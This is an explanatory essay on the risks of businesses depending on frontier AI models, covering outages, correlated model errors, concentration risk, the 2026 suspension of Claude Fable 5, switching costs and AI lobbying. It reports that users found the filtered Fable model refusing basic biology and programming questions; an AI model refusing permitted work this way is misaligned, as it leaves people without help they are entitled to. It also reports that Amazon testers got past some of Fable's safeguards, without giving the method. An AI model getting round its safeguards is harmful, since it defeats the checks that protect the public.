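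Two days later, ChatGPT had problems for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026*. The problems affected ChatGPT's conversations, its workplace version and the web version of Codex. The API wasn't listed as affected, so applications built on OpenAI's models may have kept working.

Error rates rose in both November incidents, but some requests still succeeded. The hospital example is more severe because the whole service stops for a day. An outage of an hour or two mostly delays work, which matters much more to a hospital than to an advertising agency.

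Customers notice an outage quickly, but a drop in quality can go unrecognised for weeks. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic described three bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. Meanwhile, any firm that passed Claude's answers straight to its customers could have passed on the same faults.

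### Different models, the same mistake

Even a model that is working normally makes mistakes, and firms that use the same model share them. Economists and computer scientists call widespread reliance on one decision-making system "algorithmic monoculture". Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan developed the best-known formal model of it in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring system can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than separate, less consistent judges would.

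A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. A manager has a 50 percent chance of ranking the good applicant first, and an AI model has a 60 percent chance. When either ranks someone else first, the good applicant is equally likely to come second or third.

| How the firms choose | Chance that each hires the good applicant |
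| --- | --- |
| Both rely on their own managers | 40.6% |
| One uses the model, the other its manager | 47.5% with the model, 37.5% with the manager |
| Both use the model | 40.0% |

Each firm does better with the model whatever the other does, so both use it. Both then do slightly worse than if neither had used it. If the first firm hires the wrong person on the model's advice, the second uses the same faulty ranking and finds the good applicant only half the time. A second manager with an independent opinion would find that applicant 62.5 percent of the time.

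The loss here is small, and it disappears if the model is accurate enough. If the model ranked the good applicant first 70 percent of the time, each firm would hire that person 42.5 percent of the time, more often than with two managers.

Firms that choose different AI products can still face this problem, because those products may run on the same model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites an argument by Bommasani and colleagues that a shared base model spreads its biases to every application built on it. Separately trained models also make many of the same mistakes.

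*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the match rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

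Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This makes it harder for a firm to get both quality and independence, because the best models may be the least likely to catch one another's errors.

Comparing models' shared mistakes with random guessing can overstate how alike the models are, though. Suppose one wrong answer is so tempting that 70 percent of those who err choose it, while the other two attract 15 percent each. Two people answering independently would then choose the same wrong answer on 53.5 percent of the questions they both missed. Errors in the answer key would also make good models seem to err together, because their shared correct answers would be marked wrong.

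Jo (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we include. Jo shows that different choices can lead to drastically different conclusions.

This matters a great deal for judging whether AI has made mistakes more uniform than they were among human experts. It matters less to a firm that uses one model to check another, because the check fails if both models give the same plausible but wrong answer, regardless of why they agree.

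Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated hiring, using real job descriptions and CVs. Each firm had a model rank the applicants for a job and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms all used the same model, 75 percent of applicants got no interview. When each firm picked a model at random from those in the study, about 20 percent got none. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent.

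So using different models helped a lot, but far less than independent choices would have. Some of those 20 percent were probably unsuited to the job, and 20 careful managers might have rejected them too. The researchers also cite Peng and Garg's argument that a shared model can benefit applicants on average, because firms still hire about as many people and those who receive several offers have more choice.

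*Monoculture Robust Learning* cites earlier research showing that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that give different answers in individual cases. Ordinary training often doesn't produce this variety unless developers aim for it, and they have little reason to if customers pay only for accuracy.

### Shared security flaws

An attacker who finds a flaw in something thousands of firms use can attack all of them. In its report, the Bank of England sets out three scenarios for how frontier AI could affect security in finance, but doesn't give them probabilities.

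In the best case, defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. But firms may then depend on a handful of AI companies for this work, which the Bank describes as a new kind of concentration risk.

In the middle case, large firms defend themselves well, but problems at a shared supplier still disrupt many of them. An attacker might break into the supplier, or the supplier might shut down a service as a precaution. Even a bank with excellent security would lose the service either way.

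In the worst case, AI finds flaws much faster than anyone can repair them. Attackers could exploit the same flaw at several firms at once, and a supplier might not have enough staff to help all its customers. Firms might also rush out repairs without testing them properly, and a bad repair to a shared component can cause an outage.

The number of known flaws is already rising quickly. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had used its Mythos Preview model to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Some of the rest may be false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its usual number.

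Models can also spread a flaw through the code they write. Many small apps built with AI lack the access rules that would have prevented the exposure of Moltbook's data. If a popular model tends to make a particular mistake, an attacker who learns to recognise it can search for it across thousands of unrelated apps.

### What financial regulators look for

Banks and insurers lend to one another, share payment systems and use many of the same suppliers, so financial regulators have studied this kind of risk for longer than most other regulators. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of financial regulators from 24 countries and several international bodies. Its 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, offers ways to tell when dependence on an AI supplier has become dangerous.

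The table sets out three of its main criteria. The figures come from a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority.

| Criterion | One way to measure it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criticality: would a failure seriously harm the firm? | Number of critical AI services bought from outside | Firms rated about 16% of AI uses supplied by third parties as highly important |
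| Concentration: how many firms rely on the same supplier? | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier | The top three model suppliers made up 44% of those named, up from 18% in 2022 |
| Substitutability: how easily could the firm switch? | Time and cost of moving to another service | The board found little sign that regulators examine this in depth |

A supplier is most dangerous when many businesses depend on it, its failure would do serious harm, and they have no substitute ready. If every bank used the same model to write advertisements, an outage would hardly matter. If they all used it to screen payments for fraud, a failure could delay wages and rent across the country, unless the banks had another system ready.

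The British figures show concentration rising while most uses were still minor. But they date from 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. Firms also judged for themselves which uses were important, and they may not know all the ways they use AI. A bank that buys no AI directly can still depend on a model through its accounting software or a call-centre contractor, so the board suggests counting these indirect uses too.

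In financial markets, firms can also do damage by all acting in the same way. If many funds use the same model to interpret bad news and all of them sell, prices fall further than the news alone would justify. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that AI was having this effect. The Bank of England's report says that trading firms use the more autonomous kinds of AI mostly for research, programming and monitoring rather than for unsupervised trading. The Bank is helping to build a simulated market in which AI agents manage portfolios, so regulators can watch how they behave together.

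Some evidence suggests that traders already rely on a shared model. The board cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors used ChatGPT for its outages to affect the market, but it doesn't show that they were all trading in the same direction.

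In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk was the most immediate concern about frontier AI (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He also urged financial firms to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could withstand disruption. Bailey is also Governor of the Bank of England and sits on the committee behind the Bank's July report, so the two warnings aren't independent.

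In its report, the Bank asks whether banks' current backups are good enough, or whether vital services need a substitute that can keep a basic version of them running during a long disruption. It also stresses the need to start operating Britain's regime for supervising critical suppliers.

### When sharing is safer

Sharing a hosted model has advantages. During the November 23 incident, Anthropic put a fix in place 18 minutes after announcing that it was investigating, and its customers didn't have to do anything. If thousands of firms had each run their own copy of an open-weight model with the same fault, each would have had to find out about the fix and install it, and some never would have.

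A large supplier can also afford security that a small firm can't. Security work costing $10 million would bankrupt most application firms, but a model maker with 10,000 business customers could pay for it with $1,000 from each. The Bank of England notes that smaller financial firms often have less money and expertise for security, and the Financial Stability Board accepts that well-resourced suppliers can make their customers more resilient. But an attacker gains far more by breaking into a supplier with 10,000 customers than by breaking into one small firm.

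When losses add up across firms, as lost sales do, a shared supplier that fails half as often as separate suppliers would does half the damage over time. The case against sharing a supplier is strongest where firms normally cover for one another, as the translators do, or where one failure causes others.

A business that uses two suppliers can keep many of these advantages, but only if the suppliers really are separate. If each fails on 1 percent of days and the failures are independent, both will be down on the same day about once in 27 years. If half of each supplier's failures come from a data centre they share, both will be down about once every 200 days.

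The backup also needs spare capacity. If a supplier that handles 40 percent of all work went down and every customer switched to the others, the remaining suppliers would have to handle two-thirds more work than usual, when model makers are already short of chips. A backup that works when one firm tests it during a quiet period may not work when every firm needs it. Each extra supplier also makes a firm's systems more complicated, which the Financial Stability Board warns can make them harder to manage.

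A second model helps even less against mistakes. Suppose a contract-review firm's model makes an error in 500 of every 10,000 contracts, and a second model checks its work. If the second model misses 5 percent of those errors, 25 get through, but if the two models tend to make the same errors and the second misses 40 percent, 200 get through. The firm may then trust the results more because two models agreed.

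The firm can find out which case it is in by running both models on a few hundred old contracts whose problems its lawyers already know. The same test would show whether the second model could take over if the first supplier withdrew its model.

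## Can a model be withdrawn once businesses depend on it?

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, the strongest model then on general sale, for every customer worldwide. It did so because the U.S. government had restricted the model that afternoon over a reported weakness in its safeguards. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, the restricted version for trusted partners. Amazon, an Anthropic investor, tested Fable that week and found a way past some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

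At 1 p.m. on June 12, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which cites a source at the company. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it covered them wherever they were, including those who worked for Anthropic. The law firm Steptoe explains that once the government puts export controls on a technology, letting a foreign national use it counts as an export to that person's home country, even if the person is in California. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

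Companies that resell Claude had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 too. Amazon's cloud business revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. GitHub (2026) suspended the model in its programming tool Copilot, apologised, and told customers that other Claude models still worked.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed it was working again on Amazon's cloud on July 1.

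### Two accounts of why it happened

The administration says Anthropic left it no choice. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Dario Amodei had refused to deal with the problem and that the government had issued the order reluctantly. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that officials told Politico they had spent hours begging the company to cooperate.

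The weakness in Fable may not have been the only reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign customer's alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

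In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the weakness was narrow, that other companies' public models could already produce the same results, and that the government's letter gave no details of the threat. It also said that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

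Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it. About 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the ban because it took a useful tool away from defenders, according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026).

*Who pulls the plug* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds Anthropic's defence awkward because the company had described its new models as exceptionally dangerous, then argued that getting past Fable's safeguards gave an attacker nothing new. Both statements can be true if the weakness exposed only ordinary abilities. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal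 of money at stake.

If officials don't yet know how serious a weakness is, they have good reason to want the model offline while somebody checks. That justifies a suspension of a few days better than one of nearly three weeks, although Anthropic was working on a repair for part of that time.

### The terms of Fable's return

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named three conditions. Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and repair them, and to help with standards for later models.

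According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. When the filter blocks a request, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

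This protection also inconveniences honest customers. Anthropic said the filter would catch more harmless requests during routine programming. Within days, some users were complaining that Fable had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for such weaknesses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much a weakness adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily other people could discover the method. If governments accepted a scale like this, they could reserve sudden withdrawals for the worst cases and give companies time to fix the rest.

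### How customers managed

Most customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's strongest general model until that week. Those who wanted to leave Anthropic gave up more quality. In The Next Web's comparison on real programming problems, Fable solved 80.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model still available, solved 58.6 percent. If a firm's own work were equally hard, its programmers would have to fix about 41 of every 100 tasks they gave GPT-5.5, compared with 20 for Fable.

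A week into the suspension, builders were combining several models to get close to Fable's performance, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. Others tried open-weight models. Developers told The Information that they had been "burned" by building applications on a model that disappeared days after its release.

Executives in Europe worried less about Fable itself than about which model Washington might cut off next. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026) that almost nobody had taken that possibility seriously before, and that there was no ready alternative to American models.

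Few customers seem to have left Anthropic for good. *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, based on spending data from the American customers of the payment company Ramp, found that 43.5 percent of businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. A Financial Times article, copied to the Link mailing list as *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, said Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's decision, and then recovered.

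Fable did less well than Anthropic itself. Fortune (2026) reported from Ramp's data that two months after its release, Fable accounted for 11 percent of what firms spent with Anthropic, and that share had stopped growing. According to Willison, Opus 4.8, which had stayed online throughout, accounted for 28 percent in July. Some firms may have avoided Fable because they no longer trusted it to stay available, but it was also much more expensive.

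The June withdrawal was an easy test because nobody had spent more than three days building on the finished product, and the models they had used the week before were still running. A hospital that had relied on one model for a year might have rewritten its procedures around it, moved staff to other jobs and let its old software lapse. Going back would then take far longer than selecting another model. Losing every Claude model at once would also have been much worse, because Anthropic's customers would have had to find capacity on other companies' chips.

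Foreign customers learned that a supplier's timetable gives them little protection. The AWS documentation page *Claude Fable 5* says the model will reach the end of its life no sooner than June 9, 2027, after a legacy period of at least six months. A business could reasonably plan around that schedule, but it doesn't bind the U.S. government.

### Withdrawals with more notice

Model makers and resellers often retire old models. On March 31, 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove Claude Sonnet 4 from Copilot on May 6 and told customers to move to Sonnet 4.6. On July 31, GitHub (2026) gave similar notice for six more models. One was Sonnet 4.6, which individuals who had paid for a year could keep using.

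The table compares these retirements with Fable's suspension and with the Pentagon's order to remove Claude from its systems.

| Withdrawal | Time between the order or announcement and the deadline | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Under 5 hours | Other Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in Copilot, May 2026 | 36 days | Sonnet 4.6 |
| Six models in Copilot, September 2026 | 32 days | Newer models that GitHub named |
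| Claude at the Pentagon, ordered in March 2026 | 180 days | Models from other companies |

A planned retirement is easier for businesses to handle because the replacement is usually better and comes from the same developer. Businesses still have to test it, and a firm that moved from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 in May had to move again by September.

Of the cases here, the Pentagon comes closest to a customer that already depended on a model. It declared Claude a risk to national security but gave itself 180 days to remove it. The dispute was about contract terms, so the Pentagon had less reason to hurry than if it had found a dangerous fault. But if a large organisation really needs 180 days to replace a model, it can't quickly replace a faulty one either. It would have to keep using the model while somebody repaired it, or stop the work that depends on it.

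A supplier can also cut off a single customer, as Anthropic did with Windsurf in 2025. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic cut off a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos in spring 2026, soon after the U.S. government asked it to. Some reports identified the company as SK Telecom of South Korea, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. When only one customer loses access, its competitors keep working and can take its clients, so the business may suffer severe harm that the public barely notices.

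### What switching costs, and who prepares for it

A switching cost is the money, time and lost quality involved in moving a product from one model to another. A firm may be able to redirect its requests to a different model in minutes, but it also has to adjust its instructions, repeat its tests and perhaps ask clients whether a new company may handle their documents. Even a model inside a tool the firm already uses can need approval. GitHub, for example, left Fable switched off for business customers until an administrator accepted its conditions.

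Suppose a contract-review firm earns $5,000 each working day. If its model is withdrawn and it has no backup, it needs 15 days to get another one working and loses $75,000. If it has a second model prepared, it loses one day and $5,000. The backup therefore saves $70,000 each time a model is withdrawn, but keeping it tested and ready costs $14,000 a year.

If there is a 15 percent chance each year of losing the model, a backup saves the firm an average of $10,500 a year. The backup costs $14,000, so a firm that considers only its own money won't prepare one. But a long stoppage would also delay deals for the companies on the other side of the contracts. If the backup would save them $70,000 in a stoppage, as it would the firm, the combined average saving is $21,000 a year, which is more than the backup costs.

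A second model has other uses, which may make it worth the firm's while to prepare one. If the firm could get $4,000 a year off its bill by threatening to switch, as Rippling's suppliers learned a customer can do, the net cost of preparing would fall to $10,000. The firm would then prepare out of self-interest.

Companies moved to Claude Code in large numbers within a few months around the start of 2026, often replacing Copilot or Cursor, according to Bratton in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*. It has kept its lead since then, even though customers' bills have risen sharply. Customers may prefer it, or they may have built so much around it that leaving has become expensive.

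### Planning for a model to disappear

Firms can make switching models easier with software that routes each request to one of several models. When Fable had faults in Copilot on July 16, users could avoid them by picking another model or letting Copilot choose, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). Routing software only helps if the firm has already checked that the other model does the job well enough.

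The law firm Mishcon de Reya says most agreements with AI suppliers let the supplier suspend service to comply with regulation. A customer that loses a model this way may have no claim to compensation. The firm advises businesses to work out what they would do if a model became unavailable at 48 hours' notice or less, and warns banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations that their regulators will ask about this.

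*Total Recall*, from the research and consulting firm Forrester, suggests uncovering hidden dependence on a model by asking software suppliers how they choose their models, when those models change and how they will tell customers about the changes. An application firm that can answer these questions can help reassure nervous clients.

Checking who users are would let developers withdraw a model more selectively. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that AI developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls that evaluate users' nationality. If Anthropic had known every user's nationality in June, Americans could have kept using Fable. But developers would have to hold more personal information about millions of people, and foreign customers would still have lost access.

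For a firm outside the United States, a second American supplier offers little protection against a US government order. A French bank that used Claude with GPT as its backup, for example, could lose access to both for the same reason. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government also required an early look at OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

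An open-weight model gives stronger protection, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy, but the firm gives up some quality. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated its V4 model was three to six months behind the best. The Pro version of V4 cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable.

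For some jobs, a slightly older model is all the backup a firm needs. Spellbook could probably keep reviewing ordinary contracts for a few weeks with a model only as good as last winter's, but such a model might not be enough for a security company trying to find new flaws before attackers do.

Many firms still choose not to spend much to avoid this risk. Birchall cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43 percent of respondents said cost and performance mattered more than concerns about sovereignty, meaning control over where their AI runs and who runs it. As a cloud provider, CUDO has no obvious reason to understate the demand for alternatives.

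### Easy switching can help or hurt safety

Suppose 10,000 firms like the contract-review business use the same model, and researchers find a serious weakness that will take a month to repair. If the model stays online for that month, the expected harm to the public is $300 million. If the government withdraws it and the firms have no backups, they lose $75,000 each, or $750 million in total. If they all have backups, they lose only $50 million in total.

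Withdrawing the model costs more than it saves unless firms have backups, in which case withdrawal leaves society $250 million better off. A firm that prepares a second model for its own benefit also makes the first easier to shut down when that model becomes dangerous.

Withdrawing a model improves safety only if its replacement is safer. If Anthropic was right that other public models could produce everything in Amazon's report, an attacker who lost access to Fable in June could have used one of them instead. In that case, the withdrawal took a better tool away from defenders and did little to hinder attackers.

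But customers who can switch easily can also leave a model maker for being careful. Suppose a new safeguard costs each business customer $3,000 a year by blocking some legitimate requests, but prevents $10,000 of harm to outsiders per customer. A competitor sells an equally good model without the safeguard. A customer that looks one year ahead will stay if switching costs $5,000, but will leave if it costs $1,000, and outsiders will then lose the protection.

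High switching costs only postpone the problem. Over two years the safeguard costs the customer $6,000, so it would save money by leaving even if moving cost $5,000. New customers, who have nothing to move, would choose the competitor from the start.

There were hints of this after Fable came back. On July 12, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winning users simply because of the uncertainty over access to Fable. However, Willison was urging Anthropic to keep Fable permanently in its subscription plans, which was a decision about price and capacity as well as risk. The Financial Times article reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35 percent so far that quarter, but also that GPT-5.6 cost much less than Fable. Customers had several reasons to move, and the figures don't show how much each one mattered.

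Making it harder for customers to leave a supplier would be a poor way to protect safeguards. Customers would also be stuck with careless suppliers, and model makers would have even more reason to rush out a product to win customers first. Withdrawing a dangerous model would again cost $750 million.

The customer in the example leaves because only one supplier has the safeguard. If every supplier had it, switching would cost $1,000 and save nothing. The customer could still avoid the safeguard by switching to an open-weight model, but that model would be weaker.

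A single supplier can also make its restrictions less annoying. When Fable's filter blocks a harmless programming question, the customer still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. If that answer is good enough, the safeguard barely inconveniences the customer, and a competitor without the safeguard has less of an advantage.

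## Do businesses that depend on frontier models oppose limits on them?

Security leaders protested the Fable 5 order after it was issued. Businesses that expect a limit to cost them money can also fight it while legislators are still deciding whether to pass it.

### Why a small group can beat a large one

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few companies often get their way against millions of people. Anyone who campaigns for a policy puts in their own effort but shares the benefit with everyone the policy helps. One member's share may be big enough to justify the effort in a small group, but it rarely is in a large one, so most people in large groups free ride on the efforts of others.

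Suppose 10,000 firms each sell the $20 subscription from earlier examples, and each makes $144,000 a year after paying for tokens. They all buy tokens from the same model maker, which earns $81,600 a year from each firm. A proposed safety limit would cut everyone's sales by a tenth, but would prevent accidents that cost the public $300 million a year.

| Group | Effect of the limit on the whole group | Effect on each member |
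| --- | --- | --- |
| One model maker | −$81.6 million | −$81.6 million |
| 10,000 application firms | −$144 million | −$14,400 |
| 300 million people | +$300 million | +$1 |

A campaign to defeat the limit costs $5 million and has a 10 percent chance of working. The model maker would pay for all of it, because a 10 percent chance of saving $81.6 million is worth about $8.2 million. An application firm that gave $500 would improve the odds so little that it could expect only 14 cents back. Few people will write to a senator to save $1. The limit would benefit the public more than it would cost the businesses, but only the model maker has a financial reason to campaign.

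Olson allowed that a large group can still act if an organisation already serves its members for some other reason, as a trade association does when it sells them insurance and spends part of the proceeds on lobbying. Investors can play a similar role for start-ups, because they already know the companies and can collect their signatures quickly.

If this theory is right, we would expect model makers and investors to do most of the spending against limits, and application firms to speak mostly through organisations run by others.

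### Who fought over SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* explains that the bill would have required developers to reduce the risk of their models helping cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

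Very few application firms train anything that expensive, but many start-ups opposed the bill. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, organised a letter against it. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) counted more than 130 founders among the signatories. Some of their companies worked in healthcare and finance, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

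The founders warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this categorically false. The bill at that stage required developers to certify facts under penalty of perjury, so lying to the state could have been a crime, but failing to foresee misuse would not have been. Some founders may have been opposing a harsher bill than the one Wiener had written.

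The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran its own campaign, with a website and a form letter for voters to send. Transformer reported that both the firm and Y Combinator owned stakes in OpenAI. When an investor in both start-ups and the company that supplies them speaks for "the little guy", it is hard to tell which investment it is protecting.

Engine (2024), an advocacy group for start-ups, explained more clearly what firms that rent models could lose. It told Wiener that these firms benefit from competition between model makers, which lowers prices and improves quality. A law that discouraged companies from training models would leave fewer suppliers. Engine also argued that certifying a model's safety before training it would be guesswork, and that the state should regulate dangerous uses instead. Taken literally, this proposal would move the burden from model makers to application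 firms, including Engine's own members, so narrow self-interest doesn't fully explain its position.

The bill also offered these firms some protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the April version required model makers to publish uniform prices and banned unlawful discrimination over price or access. Start-ups worried that their supplier would favour a competitor had a reason to want these rules, but Engine didn't mention them in its August letter.

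The large companies made broader complaints. Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", The Markup reported, and Meta said it would deter innovation. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that model makers would have to guard against harm by "subsequent third parties who make use of the model", which would make them partly responsible for what application firms did. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of business groups in its *Floor Alert* (2024), asked for a national approach instead.

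Some people with money at stake supported SB 1047. Elon Musk endorsed it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, although he owned a model maker. Anthropic's position changed. It asked for amendments in July and, after the legislature had made many of them, wrote in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) says that Anthropic opposed the bill, which is incomplete.

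The legislature passed SB 1047 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

### Do large firms want rules that hurt small ones?

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented SB 1047 as a plan by the market leaders to keep out competitors. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* likewise said the bill discriminated against start-ups. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which companies benefit themselves by shaping the rules meant to control them.

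Capture can work through fixed costs. Suppose that complying with a rule costs any model maker $5 million a year. A company with Anthropic's sales would spend less than 0.01 percent of its revenue, while a newcomer with $50 million of sales would spend 10 percent. If the newcomer left the market and the remaining suppliers raised their prices by a tenth, the firm selling the $20 subscription would pay $9,600 more a year for tokens, even though the rule doesn't apply to it.

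But in 2024 the biggest companies didn't act as though they expected to gain. Transformer found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported SB 1047, and that all the major ones were lobbying against it or belonged to groups that were. OpenAI publicly opposed the bill in August. After that, *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* challenged critics to withdraw their claim that the bill would give OpenAI a permanent monopoly.

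The penalties help explain why they opposed it. According to the Senate committee, a first violation could have cost a developer up to 10 percent of its spending on training the model, excluding labour, and later violations up to 30 percent. If that spending were $1 billion, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million. Because the penalties rise with training spending, they are a poor way to protect the developers of the largest models.

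The charge is stronger against SB 53, the weaker California law that took effect in 2026, because Anthropic, a leading model maker, did support it. The law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Anthropic was already publishing such plans. A rule that requires what a company already does burdens it little and may burden its competitors more. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lansing concludes that Anthropic wants regulation, but on its own terms.

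That is a fair suspicion, but a company that sincerely wanted safety rules would also tend to favour the ones it already followed. Most of the industry also did not treat SB 53 as a benefit. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and three other trade associations said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it.

### What $79 million bought in the 2026 elections

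By 2026 the argument had spread to congressional elections. AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), about what Anthropic earned in ten hours during the third quarter. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

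Two networks led the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic is an important backer. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

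Olson's theory would predict these donors, because each has a large enough stake to make a big donation worthwhile even if no one else gives. But they are investors and model makers, so their donations are almost no evidence of what a contract-review start-up or a freelancer wants.

| Race | Money from the two networks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores (Leading the Future); about $15 million for him (Public First) | Bores lost |
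| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (groups linked to Leading the Future) | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Leading the Future); $857,000 for Scott Singer (Public First) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Leading the Future) | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Public First) | Ricketts won |
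| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Public First) | Evans lost |

The Colorado figure comes from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). White also calculated that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. Most of that money came from crypto companies, which spent more than $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone, so the count is a poor measure of how AI companies' spending fared.

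Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and Leading the Future wanted his defeat to warn other politicians. He lost, but Public First had spent nearly twice as much supporting him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result probably made little difference to how the district's representative will vote on the issue.

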